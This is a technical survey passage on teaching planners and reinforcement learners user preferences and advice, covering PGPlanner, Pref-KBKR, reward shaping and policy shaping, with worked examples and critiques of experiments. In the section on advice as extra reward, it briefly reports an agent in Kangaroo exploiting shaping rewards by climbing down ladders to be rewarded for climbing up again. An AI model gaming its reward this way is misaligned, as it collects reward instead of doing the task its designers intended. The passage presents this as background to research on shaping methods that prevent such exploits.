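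The program has to learn the methods as well as their probabilities. It treats actions as words, plans as sentences and methods as rules of grammar. In an extended version of the paper, Li, Cushing and colleagues (2010) illustrate this with two train journeys. In one, the user buys a ticket, gets in and gets out. In the other, the user buys a day pass and gets in and out three times. Getting in and getting out form the most frequent pair, so the program makes the pair into a new task, which amounts to a ride. Both plans now consist of a purchase followed by one or more rides, and one recursive rule covers them.

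Once its rules cover all the plans, the program estimates the probability of each rule. It finds the most probable way of producing each plan from the rules, counts how often it used each rule, and takes these frequencies as the new probabilities. It repeats this until the probabilities converge.

But people often do things they would rather not do. A poor student may walk everywhere and still prefer to drive. Li and colleagues therefore also use information about which alternatives were available. Suppose a user could choose between plane and train on four trips, and took the plane three times. On six other trips the choice was between train and bicycle, and the user took the train five times. Counting trips would rank the train first, because the user took it six times and the plane only three. But the user chose the plane over the train by 3 to 1, and the train over the bicycle by 5 to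 1. From these ratios, the program infers that the user would choose the plane over the bicycle by 15 to 1, although it never saw that choice. The method assumes that people's preferences do not depend on which options are available.

They tested this correction on simulated users whose least preferred plans were most often available. The program had to pick which of two plans the user preferred. It gained a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong one, so guessing would average 0. In Logistics, a standard problem about moving packages by truck and plane, the correction raised the average score from 0.342 to 0.847. In Gold Miner, where a robot blasts through rock to reach gold, it raised the average from 0.605 to 0.706.

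The methods in these networks have no conditions (the IF part of a preference statement), so the program cannot in general learn that a user prefers trains to planes only in Europe.

### Learning from comparisons, with some plans left unranked

For any two plans, PDDL3's scores and the language of Bienvenu and colleagues either rank one above the other or treat them as equally good. Bienvenu and colleagues defend this on the grounds that it makes plans easy to compare and that decision theory makes the same assumption. However, someone who can't say which of two plans is better may not think they are equally good.

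*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) allows preferences that leave some outcomes unranked against each other. In its example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. The bee's supervisor most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then at least one other kind. The worst outcome is that it pollinates nothing, only daisies or only orchids. Two outcomes lie in between, and the supervisor does not rank them against each other: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two kinds starting with daisies or orchids.

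Rahmani and Fu represent such preferences with an automaton that follows a plan step by step, as in HPlan-P. Each state of the automaton has a rank, and some ranks are incomparable. A program compares two plans by running both through the automaton and checking the ranks of the states where they end.

The program learns this automaton from pairs of plans, each labeled to show whether one plan is better, both are equally good, or the two are incomparable. It starts with a tree that contains every plan in the data and tries to merge the tree's states, rejecting any merge that would give one state two different ranks.

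Deciding whether an automaton of a given size can fit a set of comparisons is NP-complete, so probably no efficient method always finds the smallest one. But Rahmani and Fu prove that their algorithm finds the correct automaton in polynomial time if the comparisons cover enough cases.

The algorithm needs a lot of data to cover enough cases, even for the small garden. In one experiment, a computer generated random pollination sequences and compared each with half of the others, without errors. The algorithm recovered the correct automaton in 3 of 10 trials with 100 sequences and in 9 of 10 with 200. Comparing 200 sequences this way requires at least 10,000 comparisons. A human supervisor could not realistically provide that many error-free comparisons, so the algorithm would have to select which ones to request carefully, which Rahmani and Fu leave for future work.

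## Preferences that guide a planner's search

Preferences can also help a planner before it has finished plans to compare, by indicating which options to try first. In the 1990s, programmers often supplied this kind of control knowledge as fixed rules about what a planner should never do.

### Control rules

*Control Knowledge in Planning* (Huang, Selman and Kautz, 1999) tested such rules on Logistics problems with packages bound for several cities. One rule forbids unloading a package from a plane anywhere but in the package's destination city. Another forbids a plane from leaving a city while it still holds a package for that city. Most people would find these rules too obvious to mention, but a planner without them has to consider plans that unload packages in the wrong cities.

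Huang and colleagues took the rules from an earlier planner, TLPlan, and added them to Blackbox, which turns a planning problem into a logical formula and tries to solve it. The first rule depends only on the goal, so Blackbox can delete the actions it forbids before searching. On four problems, rules of this type removed between a third and a half of the graph from which Blackbox builds its formula. The second rule depends on where the packages are at the time, so Blackbox adds it to the formula as a constraint. Together, the two types of rule cut the time for the hardest problem from 3,522 seconds to 60.

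TLPlan solved the same problem in only 4 seconds, but its plan took 24 time steps, compared with 15 for Blackbox. Huang and colleagues found that some of TLPlan's plans used a single plane for every package while the others stood idle. One cause was a rule that keeps a plane on the ground while there are still packages to collect at its location, which excludes any plan in which a second plane collects them later. The rule suits someone who prefers fewer actions (TLPlan's plan had 89 and Blackbox's 107) to faster delivery. The planner cannot recover plans that a control rule excludes, so whoever writes the rule has to foresee when those plans would be better.

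### Advisable planners

Control rules usually come from a programmer who knows both the problem and the planner. *Advisable Planning Systems* (Myers, 1996) proposed a planner that would take advice from its users instead. *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners* (Myers, 1996) provided a formal language for the advice and an HTN-style algorithm that finds plans satisfying it.

*Domain Metatheories* (Myers, 2000) gives an example from travel planning: "Don't fly between cities less than 200 miles apart." This advice has a condition, a task and a method to avoid, so it is a preference statement with an empty preferred set. The user does not need to know which methods the planner has, because the designer labels each method with features such as *Air*, *Land* or *Public*, and advice against flying covers every method labelled *Air*. Users can also give advice about the objects in a plan,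 for example by asking for three-star hotels in Scotland or refusing domestic flights with layovers of more than 90 minutes.

In the basic version of this system, the planner treats advice as hard constraints and returns no plan if it cannot satisfy all of them. A traveller who rules out both short flights and boats would get no plan for reaching a nearby island. *Planning with Conflicting Advice* (Myers, 2000) compares two ways to handle such conflicts. Under soft enforcement, the planner favours choices that fit the advice but disregards any advice that causes a conflict. This is fast, but the planner may drop more advice than it has to. The other method searches subsets of the advice for one that the planner can satisfy in full, and its results improve the longer it runs.

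Users of these planners still have to work out what advice to give. Das and colleagues designed a planner that queries users for advice during planning, because they see two problems with collecting it all beforehand. People tend to offer obvious advice that the planner could have derived without them, and the planner may never reach the situations that the advice covers.

### How PGPlanner chooses a method

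PGPlanner first appeared in *Active preference elicitation for planning* (Das, Islam and colleagues, 2017). The fuller 2018 paper describes a search that repeats these steps:

1. Take the next task. If a single action can carry it out, add that action to the plan.
2. Otherwise, find every method that fits the task and simulate what happens after each one for a fixed number of steps. This simulation is called a roll-out.
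3. Give each method a score, and convert the scores into probabilities.
4. If the probabilities are too even, show the expert the current state and task and ask for a preference. Store the answer and calculate the scores again.
5. Split the task using the most probable method. If this leads to a dead end, come back and try the next most probable one.

The score of a method $m$ is

$$s(m)=\frac{1}{L_m}+\frac{1}{D_m}+A_m$$

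$L_m$ is the length of the plan after the roll-out, and $D_m$ is the number of goal conditions that are still unmet. Short plans that end near the goal therefore score highly. $A_m$ is the number of stored preference statements that apply here and prefer $m$, minus the number that apply and avoid it. The planner turns scores into probabilities with a Boltzmann distribution, which makes each probability proportional to $e^{s(m)}$:

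$$p(m)=\frac{e^{s(m)}}{\sum_{x}e^{s(x)}}$$

It then measures how even the probabilities are by their entropy:

$$U=\sum_m p(m)\log\frac{1}{p(m)}$$

Entropy is zero when one method has all the probability, and highest when every method is equally probable. Das and colleagues set the threshold for asking at 0.5. They tried other values and report that 0.5 worked well throughout.

Suppose the builders from the earlier example can lay a foundation with trenches, piles or a slab. The roll-outs for these options produce plans of 4, 5 and 4 actions, which leave 2, 2 and 4 goal conditions unmet, respectively. The planner queries the expert, who prefers trenches and wants to avoid a slab.

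| Method | Score before advice | Probability | Score after advice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trenches | 0.75 | 36.6% | 1.75 | 68.7% |
| Piles | 0.70 | 34.8% | 0.70 | 24.0% |
| Slab | 0.50 | 28.5% | −0.50 | 7.2% |

With natural logarithms, the entropy before the advice is about 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three methods, so the planner is almost as uncertain as it can be. The advice lowers it to about 0.79, which is still above the threshold. The planner does not ask twice about the same task in the same place, so it goes ahead with trenches. But if it later has to lay another foundation and the roll-outs are similar, it will ask again, even though it already has a statement that applies.

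A more complete answer would not have prevented this. If the expert had preferred trenches to both alternatives, the entropy would have been 0.62. It falls below 0.5, to 0.42, only with a second statement of preference for trenches and against a slab.

### How often the planner asks

With natural logarithms, the planner will ask for advice at every choice among three or more methods that no stored statement covers, whatever the roll-out results. The threshold therefore doesn't limit questions to unusually difficult choices. $L_m$ and $D_m$ are whole numbers, so each inverse is at most 1, and a method's score before any advice lies between 0 and 2. With three methods, the entropy is lowest when one scores 2 and the others score almost 0, and even then it is 0.67, which is above the threshold. The exception is a roll-out that reaches the goal. $D_m$ is then zero and the formula gives no score,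 so the program needs a special rule.

With only two methods, the planner can decide without help if one scores about 1.4 points higher than the other. This will be rare, because taking inverses shrinks the differences between long plans. If two roll-outs each leave five goals unmet, a plan with 20 actions scores 0.25 and one with 40 actions scores 0.225, which is nearly a tie.

These figures depend on the base of the logarithm, which Das and colleagues do not state, so the same threshold can make the planner ask at almost every choice or only rarely. In base 2, the entropy in the foundation example is 1.58 before the advice and 1.14 after it, and the planner would ask at every uncovered choice, even between two methods. In base 10, the entropy starts at 0.47, and the planner would never ask about a choice among three or fewer methods, including the one about the foundation.

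The formula also differs between versions of the paper. In a shorter version from the same year, Das and colleagues add plan length, distance and the inverse of the preference score. Taken literally, that formula gives longer plans higher probabilities, and it is undefined when no preferences apply, as at the start of every run. The longer paper's formula avoids both problems. The shorter version does mention a budget for the planner's questions. If the planner asks at nearly every choice that no preference covers, the budget may limit the number of questions more than the threshold does.

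High entropy also doesn't always mean that a question is worth asking. In the foundation example, trenches already had the highest score before the expert answered, so the answer didn't change the planner's choice. If all three foundations were equally good, the entropy would be at its maximum, but no answer could improve the plan. Chajewska and colleagues' program for patients avoided such questions by estimating how much an answer would improve the decision. Das and colleagues note that the planner could use a different measure, such as the cost of reaching the goal.

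### How much weight the advice has

Das and colleagues describe their preferences as soft, which they say lets the planner balance a fallible expert against a complex search, but their formula heavily favors the expert. Before any advice, two methods' scores always differ by less than 2. When the expert prefers one method and avoids the other in a statement, the first score rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, which shifts the difference by 2. The preferred method therefore always scores higher than the avoided one, however badly its roll-out went, unless another statement contradicts the first. The roll-outs matter mainly for ranking methods within the same set and for placing methods that the expert did not mention.

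The preferences are soft in the different sense that an avoided method stays on the planner's list, whereas Blackbox deletes forbidden actions. If the preferred method leads to a dead end, the planner backs up and tries the others, so bad advice can slow the search but does not remove any valid plans from it.

This protects PGPlanner from advice that can't produce a complete plan, but it can still end up with a poor plan because it stops at the first complete one it finds. If the expert recommends piles, and piles work but take three times as many actions as trenches, PGPlanner never tries trenches. HTNPlan-P, by contrast, keeps searching for better plans after it finds one.

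An expert who thinks all the listed methods are poor can also answer with a complete plan for the subtask. This option may become more useful as people write fewer methods by hand. *HPlan Proceedings 2025* (2025), from a workshop on hierarchical planning, includes work on generating hierarchical models with language models.

### Experiments in twelve domains

Das and colleagues built PGPlanner on JSHOP, an existing HTN planner, and tested it on 190 problems in 12 domains. Eleven of the domains are standard, including card games, deliveries and satellite observations. The twelfth is a version of Blocks World in which the program uses sensors to read the positions of real blocks on a table. Each planner ran for 10 minutes.

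The experiments compared PGPlanner with three alternatives: a planner with no preferences, one that asked for preferences at random moments, and one that received all its preferences upfront, modelled on the work of Sohrabi and colleagues. PGPlanner solved the largest share of problems in all 12 domains. The planner with upfront preferences solved more than the one that asked at random moments in 9 of them. On problems that every planner solved, PGPlanner also produced the shortest plans on average in every domain. That comparison leaves out the problems that only some of the planners could solve, which are probably the hardest.

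Das and colleagues tested whether PGPlanner did better only because it received more advice. In six domains, they plotted the share of problems solved against the number of questions asked. PGPlanner solved more problems than the upfront planner in all six when it had received as many answers as the upfront planner had preferences. This is the best evidence in the paper for asking during the search, because it holds the amount of advice constant.

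To explain the result, Das and colleagues counted how often a preference applied during the search and how often it changed the planner's decision. Upfront preferences applied at least 20% less often than preferences the planner had asked for, or about two fewer times on average. When upfront preferences applied, they changed 77.17% of decisions, compared with 86.88% for requested preferences. The gap varied a good deal between domains.

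| Domain | Decisions changed by requested preferences | Decisions changed by upfront preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Freecell | 91.9% | 70.6% |
| Depots | 86.3% | 75.6% |
| Towers of Hanoi | 84.7% | 74.0% |
| Mystery | 87.0% | 86.0% |
| Rockets | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Preferences can change a planner's decisions for the worse. In Depots, a domain about moving and stacking crates, upfront preferences applied and changed decisions, but led to much longer plans on two problems. In Freecell, a card game, one upfront preference for moves that finish a card immediately changed only a few decisions but made the plans shorter. Depots and Towers of Hanoi have almost the same gap in the table, but upfront preferences produced much worse plans than PGPlanner in Depots and only slightly worse plans in Towers of Hanoi, where the advice was to avoid empty pegs.

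Das and colleagues suggest that people can write good upfront advice for Freecell and Towers of Hanoi after a little practice, because these games are intuitive. In other domains, the situations that will come up are hard to foresee. This suggests that asking the expert for advice during the search is most useful when the expert knows what to do in a given situation but cannot predict which situations the planner will reach.

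The person who designed and ran the experiments also acted as the expert and wrote the upfront preferences. That person knew how PGPlanner worked and which method it was meant to beat. As a check, Das and colleagues saved the answers from the active runs and gave the same statements to the upfront planner. It is unclear whether the percentages above come from that check or from preferences written in advance. Either way, the experiments show how well PGPlanner works with answers from someone who understands it.

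### The case for asking early

Das and colleagues also argue that a planner should ask its questions early. They begin with a result that they take from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. An imitation learner copies an expert's behaviour. Its own mistakes take it into situations for which the expert's examples did not prepare it, where it makes further mistakes, so errors compound. Applied to planning, the result is an upper bound on cost:

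$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+kT\bar{\epsilon}$$

Here the policy $\pi$ is the planner's rule for choosing methods, and $J(\pi)$ is the total expected cost of planning with it. The best policy is $\pi^*$, $T$ is the length of the task, $k$ is the number of steps to the goal, and $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the average chance of choosing a wrong method. Das and colleagues then compare asking at step $i$ with asking at a later step $j$. They say that rearranging the terms gives

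$$J_{\pi_i}-J_{\pi_j}=\Delta(j-i)$$

where $\Delta$ is the expected change in error, which they assume is the same at both steps. They conclude that asking early can reduce the expected cost.

The equality does not follow from the bound, because the difference between two upper bounds need not match the difference between the actual costs. If the cost is at most 14 when asking early and at most 20 when asking late, the actual costs could still be 13 and 11. Also, since $j$ is larger than $i$, a positive $\Delta$ would give asking early a higher cost. The conclusion needs a negative $\Delta$, meaning that advice reduces the error, and this assumes that the advice is good.

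Backtracking provides a simpler argument. In the earlier example of ten choices among three methods, a wrong first choice that makes the task impossible can send the planner through all 19,683 combinations of the other nine before it returns to the first, while a wrong last choice wastes one attempt. This argument applies only to choices that lead to dead ends. When every method eventually works, a wrong choice just makes the plan longer, and a late choice can add as many actions as an early one.

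In the experiments, PGPlanner had acquired 80% of its preferences by 60% of the way down the hierarchy. Das and colleagues present this as support for their analysis, but the figure measures only when the planner asked. Evenly spaced questions would have produced 60% by that point, so the planner asked only modestly more often early on. It would have done so even if timing made no difference, because it stores each answer, and earlier answers are more likely to cover later choices. Testing the claim would require comparing planners that ask the same number of questions at different depths.

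### Bad advice and advice from other people

Das and colleagues acknowledge that PGPlanner assumes the advice is good and does not check it. An inverse reinforcement learner can weigh advice against demonstrations, but PGPlanner has only its own roll-outs. They say that an explicit trade-off between advice and roll-outs would not be enough, and leave the problem for later work. They also suggest asking different experts about different subtasks.

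They also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the planner's probabilities are from those of the best policy, and show that advice helps when it reduces this divergence. That is nearly a definition of good advice, but the same measure can also show how much harm bad advice could do. If only one method is right, the divergence is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the planner gives to that method. In the foundation example, if trenches are right, the advice reduces the divergence from 1.00 to 0.38. If the slab is right, the same advice increases the divergence from 1.25 to 2.63, a change about twice as large.

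Das and colleagues left user studies for future work, so it is unknown how often real experts would give wrong answers. The abstract of the journal version, *Planning with Actively Eliciting Preferences* (Das, Odom and colleagues, 2019), repeats the claim that the method reduces the burden on the expert but mentions no user study. The 2018 experiments measured this burden by the number of preferences. Answering a question during a search may take more effort than writing a rule in advance, because the expert first has to understand the state and the unfinished plan.

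The closest evidence from people outside a research team concerns upfront advice. Kim, Banks and Shah (2017), in *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users’ High-level Strategies*, recruited 36 people, mostly students, to solve two competition problems by hand, one about flying passengers between cities and the other about pointing satellites at targets. The participants also described their strategies, such as bringing all the passengers together in one city. Two experimenters translated 53 of the 72 strategies into PDDL3 preferences, at about three minutes per strategy, and gave them to existing planners. The other 19 were too vague to translate, including advice to "pass by any bottlenecks".

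Kim and colleagues report that the strategies improved plans by 12.6% on average. That figure matches the mean of the four conditions in which the problems involved quantities, such as fuel, or actions that take time. Improvements in those conditions ranged from 9.8% to 15.9%. In the simplest version of the two problems, plans improved by 1.7% in one and worsened by 2.5% in the other, and neither change was statistically significant. The mean improvement over all six conditions is 8.2%.

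These participants were not experts and had no special knowledge of the planners, so the study supports the idea that ordinary people's advice can help a planner with difficult problems. However, the planner left much of their knowledge unused. In five of the six conditions, the participants' own plans cost less on average than the plans the planner produced with their strategies. In the passenger problem with fuel, the strategies lowered the planner's average cost from 18,210 to 15,840, while the participants' own plans averaged 7,869.

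## Preferences between actions in reinforcement learning

Unlike PGPlanner, a reinforcement learner keeps receiving rewards after it is given advice, so it can discover where the advice was wrong. The advice has to be strong enough to change the learner's early behaviour, but weak enough that later rewards can override it.

### Early advice-taking learners

Maclin and colleagues describe a 1992 system by Clouse and Utgoff that let a human observer step in and choose one action in the current state. Gordon and Subramanian's 1994 system accepted more general rules, of the form IF a condition holds THEN achieve certain goals, and used a genetic algorithm to adjust them to the data.

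*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) let an observer of the learner make suggestions at any time in a simple programming language. The learner estimated Q-values with a neural network, and the system turned each suggestion into new parts of that network. Lecture slides from Kansas State University (2000) on this line of work describe an agent that plays a video game and a compiler that first translates the game's terms into a form the network can use.

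Suppose the advice is to move east when an enemy is near and to the west. The system can add a hidden unit with a weight of 4 on each of the two conditions and a threshold of 6, so the unit switches on only when both conditions hold. A link from this unit then raises the Q-value of moving east. These are ordinary network weights, so later training can change them. If moving east turns out badly, training shrinks the link's weight, and if the enemy's direction turns out not to matter, it shrinks the weight on that condition.

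Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice produced statistically significant gains in reward. It helped at any stage of training, and further advice brought further gains. But their language could not express that one action was better than another. Advice to move east had to raise the Q-value of moving east by some amount, which the observer's suggestion did not specify.

### Advice that needs a number

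*Knowledge-Based Kernel Approximation* (Mangasarian, Shavlik and Wild, 2004) introduced a method for fitting a function to data and prior knowledge at the same time. The knowledge takes the form of inequalities that the function must satisfy throughout a region. Applied to reinforcement learning, this method became knowledge-based kernel regression (KBKR), in which the adviser sets a limit on one action's Q-value. In the simulated football game BreakAway, for example, the advice for a close shot with a clear angle is that the Q-value of shooting is at least 1.

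A coach would struggle to supply the limit of 1, because a Q-value depends on the reward scheme as well as on football. In the 2005 version of BreakAway, a goal earns 2, a missed shot earns 0 and any other ending earns -1. A 2006 paper by some of the same researchers illustrates KBKR with the same rule and a limit of 0.9, but in its version of the game a goal earns 1 and every other ending earns 0, so a Q-value of 0.9 would mean a 90% chance of scoring.

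Q-values also depend on what the players do next. Passing to a teammate who shoots at random is worth little, but may be worth a lot after that teammate has practiced for 10,000 games. A fixed limit can therefore be too high for beginners and too low for experts. Even a correct limit may not show which action is best, since a shot worth 1 is a mistake if a pass is worth 1.2. To advise against an action, Maclin and colleagues set the upper limit from the average Q-value in the training data instead of choosing a number by hand.

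### From a preference to a few linear constraints

Their preference version, Pref-KBKR, constrains the difference between two Q-values. The learner estimates the Q-value of each action $a$ as a weighted sum of the measurements in $x$ plus an offset, $Q_a(x)=w_a\cdot x+b_a$. For a preferred action $p$ and a non-preferred action $n$, the advice becomes

$$Bx\le d\;\Rightarrow\;(w_p-w_n)\cdot x+(b_p-b_n)\ge\beta$$

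The learner has to find weights and offsets that make this true. The region $Bx\le d$ contains infinitely many states, so the program cannot check them one by one. It only needs to check the worst state, the one where the preferred action has the smallest lead. Finding that state is a linear programming problem, and duality, a standard result about such problems, replaces the search with a simpler question. The advice holds throughout the region exactly when there is a list of multipliers $u$, one for each condition, such that

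$$B^{\top}u=-(w_p-w_n),\qquad -d\cdot u+(b_p-b_n)\ge\beta,\qquad u\ge 0$$

Such multipliers are enough to guarantee the preference throughout the region. By the first equation, $(w_p-w_n)\cdot x$ equals $-u\cdot Bx$. In the region, $Bx$ is at most $d$, and $u$ is never negative, so this quantity is at least $-u\cdot d$. Adding the offsets gives at least $\beta$, by the second condition. Maclin and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the region contains at least one state and no suitable multipliers exist, the preference fails somewhere in the region.

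The shooting rule has two conditions: the distance to the goal is at most 15 metres, and the angle is at least 25 degrees. The second has to become "minus the angle is at most −25" to fit the form $Bx\le d$. Suppose the weights for shooting minus the weights for passing are −0.1 per metre and 0.04 per degree. The first equation then gives multipliers of 0.1 and 0.04. Neither is negative, so they are allowed, and

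$$-d\cdot u=-(15\times 0.1-25\times 0.04)=-0.5$$

The offset for shooting must therefore exceed the offset for passing by at least $\beta+0.5$. The 0.5 is needed for the worst position for shooting in the region, 15 metres out with an angle of 25 degrees, where shooting scores 0.5 lower than passing on the weights alone. At 10 metres and 40 degrees, it scores 0.6 higher on the weights alone.

The rule sets no limits on the other 11 measurements, such as the time left in the game. If the weights for time differ by −0.02 per second, no multipliers satisfy the first equation, because the conditions allow the time left to be a million seconds, and passing would then have the higher value. Adding the legal range of each measurement to the conditions solves this. A game lasts at most 10 seconds, so time can lower the value of shooting relative to passing by at most 0.2, and the required difference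 in offsets rises to $\beta+0.7$. With 13 measurements, one pairwise preference adds 13 equations and one inequality, however many states it covers.

A weighted sum of distances and angles can only rise or fall steadily, so it could not represent a shot that works best from medium range. The researchers therefore also divided the measurements into overlapping intervals and gave each interval its own weight.

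### How experience overrides the advice

So far the advice is an absolute requirement. Pref-KBKR relaxes it with slack variables, which measure how far the solution misses each constraint. The program minimises a total that Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2009), in *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, summarise as

$$\text{model size}+C\times\text{data misfit}+\mu\times\text{advice misfit}$$

Data misfit is the gap between the model's Q-values and the estimates from actual games. Advice misfit has two parts, $z$ and $\zeta$, which loosen the two conditions on the multipliers:

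$$-z\le w_p-w_n+B^{\top}u\le z,\qquad -d\cdot u+\zeta\ge\beta-(b_p-b_n)$$

At the start of training, the penalty is 10 for each unit of $z$ and 100 for each unit of $\zeta$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0 and the games suggest that the offsets differ by 0.3, although the advice requires 0.5. Covering the gap of 0.2 with $\zeta$ would add a penalty of $100\times 0.2=20$. The program can instead raise the multiplier for the angle from 0.04 to 0.048. This adds $25\times 0.008=0.2$ to the left side of the second condition and misses the first by only 0.008, for a penalty of $10\times 0.008=0.08$. With distances in metres and angles in degrees, the learner would depart from this advice very easily. How closely the learner follows advice therefore depends on the units of measurement as well as on the penalties.

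Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2006), in *A Simple and Effective Method for Incorporating Advice into Kernel Methods*, criticise these slack variables for a related reason. In effect, $z$ rotates the region where the advice applies and $\zeta$ shifts it, but a person correcting the rule might want to change the region in another way, such as by shrinking it. Their alternative samples states that meet the rule's conditions and requires the preferred action to have the higher Q-value in each, with a separate slack variable for every sampled state. If the data contradict the advice in three of 100 sampled states, the learner can make exceptions for those three and follow the advice in the rest.

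The drawback of the sampling method is that it needs states that match each rule, and it must generate random ones when fewer than ten real states match. The original method can use a rule about positions that the players have never reached. The researchers tested both methods in BreakAway with the same three preference rules, which recommended moving ahead when far from the goal, passing to a teammate with a good shot, and shooting when close with a wide angle. Both methods significantly outperformed a learner without advice after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 games. The sampling method still significantly outperformed that learner after 5,000 games, and it used about half the computing time of the original method.

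### The BreakAway experiment

The task in the original 2005 test of Pref-KBKR is difficult because the attackers' sensors are noisy and passes can go astray. Attackers who choose actions at random score in fewer than 3% of games. The two attackers learned a shared model, retrained it after every 100 games, and took the action with the highest estimated Q-value 97.5% of the time. The researchers compared Pref-KBKR with numerical KBKR and with a learner that had no advice, and averaged the results of ten runs of 25,000 games for each.

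At the end, Pref-KBKR earned significantly more reward than either alternative ($p < 0.001$ in both comparisons). The researchers chose the data-misfit penalty to suit the learner without advice and did not tune the advice penalties, so tuning does not explain the advantage.

However, the preference learner and the numerical learner received different advice:

| Situation | Numerical learner | Preference learner |
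|---|---|---|
| Within 15 m of goal, angle at least 25° | Shooting is worth at least 1 | Shoot rather than do anything else |
| Over 15 m from goal, teammate closer to goal and at least 3 m from goalkeeper | Passing has a high value | Pass rather than do anything else |
| Over 15 m from goal, but closer than teammate | Moving ahead has a high value | No advice |
| Over 15 m from goal | Moving away has a low value | No advice |
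| Angle with top-left corner under 20° | Moving left has a low value | No advice |
| Angle with top-left corner over 160° | Moving right has a low value | No advice |

The numerical learner had advice about more situations, but the preference learner had stronger advice about two of them. "Shoot rather than do anything else" identifies the best action, while "shooting is worth at least 1" does not rule out a better one. The experiment does not show whether Pref-KBKR did better because comparisons are a good format, because its advice was more decisive, or because the numerical learner's four extra rules were unhelpful. A fairer test would have left out those four rules and given the numerical learner upper limits on the values of the other five actions in those two situations. The result does support the researchers' conclusion that advice about preferred actions "can be more effective" than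 advice about Q-values.

The advantage also remained at the end of the experiment, when the fading penalty had almost vanished and the advice had little direct effect on the Q-values. It probably persisted because the advice had led the players into better games earlier. Those games still influenced the model, since the learner drew half of its training examples evenly from all earlier games. In the 2006 experiment, the penalty faded much faster and was negligible after 2,000 games, but the sampling method's lead lasted for at least 3,000 more.

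### Advice from another task

Advice can come from another learner instead of a person. *Using Advice to Transfer Knowledge Acquired in One Reinforcement Learning Task to Another* (Torrey, Walker and colleagues, 2005) takes advice from a learner that had already mastered KeepAway, a game in which three players try to keep the ball away from two opponents. Players earn a reward of 1 for every time step they keep the ball, so Q-values in KeepAway measure how long a team can keep it. Copying these values into BreakAway, where the aim is to score within 10 seconds, would give the new learner misleading estimates. A preference such as "when an opponent is near, passing is better than holding the ball" is more likely to remain true in BreakAway.

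A person first matches the actions and measurements of KeepAway with those of BreakAway. The program then treats each BreakAway state as a KeepAway state. If one KeepAway action would have scored at least 1 higher than every other, the program advises the matching BreakAway action. KeepAway has no shooting, so Torrey and colleagues had the program add an imaginary teammate in the left or right side of the goal. If passing to this teammate would have been the best action, the program advises shooting.

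The five resulting pieces of advice slightly harmed performance at first but began to help after about 2,500 games. Over ten runs of 10,000 games, they led to a modestly higher chance of scoring than learning without advice. The early harm shows that a preference can carry over to a task with different rewards and still be wrong for that task; for example, a player who is good at keeping the ball may be too cautious in front of goal.

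Torrey and colleagues (2009) had a program learn readable IF-THEN rules from successful games and let people add their own. Some of the learned rules surprised the researchers. For example, one rule for shooting set a minimum distance of 6 metres from the goal, where a person would probably have set a maximum. They explained that the rule did not need a maximum because wide shooting angles occur only at reasonable distances.

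They also tested deliberately bad advice by reversing the human advice that had accompanied the rules from KeepAway, so that it told players to pass backwards and to shoot from far away at narrow angles. The learner did no worse than one without any advice, and the researchers concluded that bad advice never harms learning. But this learner also had the rules from KeepAway, which may well have helped, and the bad advice could have done harm that cancelled out this benefit. Testing this would require a learner that received only the bad advice.

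### Advice as extra reward

Another way to give advice is to reward the learner for following it. This is risky, because the learner may collect these rewards instead of doing the task. The agent in Kangaroo did this by repeatedly climbing down ladders so that it would be rewarded for climbing up again.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add rewards without this problem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Suppose the top of a ladder has a potential of 1, the bottom has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. Climbing up adds 1 and climbing down subtracts 1, so a loop adds nothing. Over a whole run, the extra rewards cancel out except for the potentials of the first and last states. If the last state has a potential of zero, the extra rewards add the same amount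 to every policy's return from a given starting state, so the best policy doesn't change.

A preference concerns actions, so it needs a potential that depends on the action too. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the extra reward

$$F=\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)$$

where $a'$ is the next action. With this reward, the learned Q-value of each action is too low by exactly $\Phi(s,a)$, so the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses. Suppose shooting is really worth 1.2 and passing 0.9, and the advice gives shooting a potential of 1 and passing 0. The learned Q-values are then 0.2 and 0.9. An agent that simply compared them would pass, so advice in favour of shooting would have discouraged it. Adding the potentials back restores 1.2 and 0.9.

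At the start of training, every learned Q-value is zero and the potentials alone determine the choice, so the agent follows the advice. As it learns, the potentials cancel out and only the real rewards matter. Unlike Pref-KBKR, this method needs no schedule for fading out the advice, but it does need exploration. If shooting is worth 0.2 and passing 0.5, the estimate for shooting falls from 1 towards 0.2, but an agent that has never tried passing still values it at 0 and keeps shooting. The guarantee also assumes that the learner can eventually estimate every Q-value accurately, which may not be possible with a weighted sum of measurements.

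The expert's preference does not determine the size of the potential, so the method again requires choosing a number. A wrong size does less damage here because it affects how fast the agent learns, not which policy is best. Suppose the agent has already learned that passing is worth 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1, and every shot ends the game with an average reward of 0.2. Passing then looks better after about 10 shots if the potential for shooting is 1, and after about 56 if it is 100.

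### Feedback as evidence about the best action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, avoid rewards and Q-values by treating feedback as evidence about which action is best. A teacher watches the agent and sometimes labels an action "right" or "wrong". Each label is correct with probability $C$. If $\Delta_a$ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for action $a$ in a given state, and only one action there is optimal, the probability that it is $a$ is proportional to

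$$\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_a}$$

This is a simplified form of their formula. If labels are correct 80% of the time, each "right" label multiplies an action's weight by 4 and each "wrong" label divides it by 4. Suppose an agent can move in four directions and has received one "right" for north and one "wrong" for east. The weights are 4 for north, 0.25 for east and 1 for each of the others, which gives probabilities of 64% for north, 4% for east and 16% for each of the others.

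The agent also estimates from its own experience how likely each action is to be optimal. The paper's algorithm, Advise, multiplies this probability by the one derived from feedback, then rescales the results. If experience alone gives north 10%, east 60%, south 20% and west 10%, the combined figures are about 47%, 18%, 24% and 12%, so two labels move north from joint last to first. As the agent gains experience, its own estimates become more extreme and outweigh a fixed amount of feedback.

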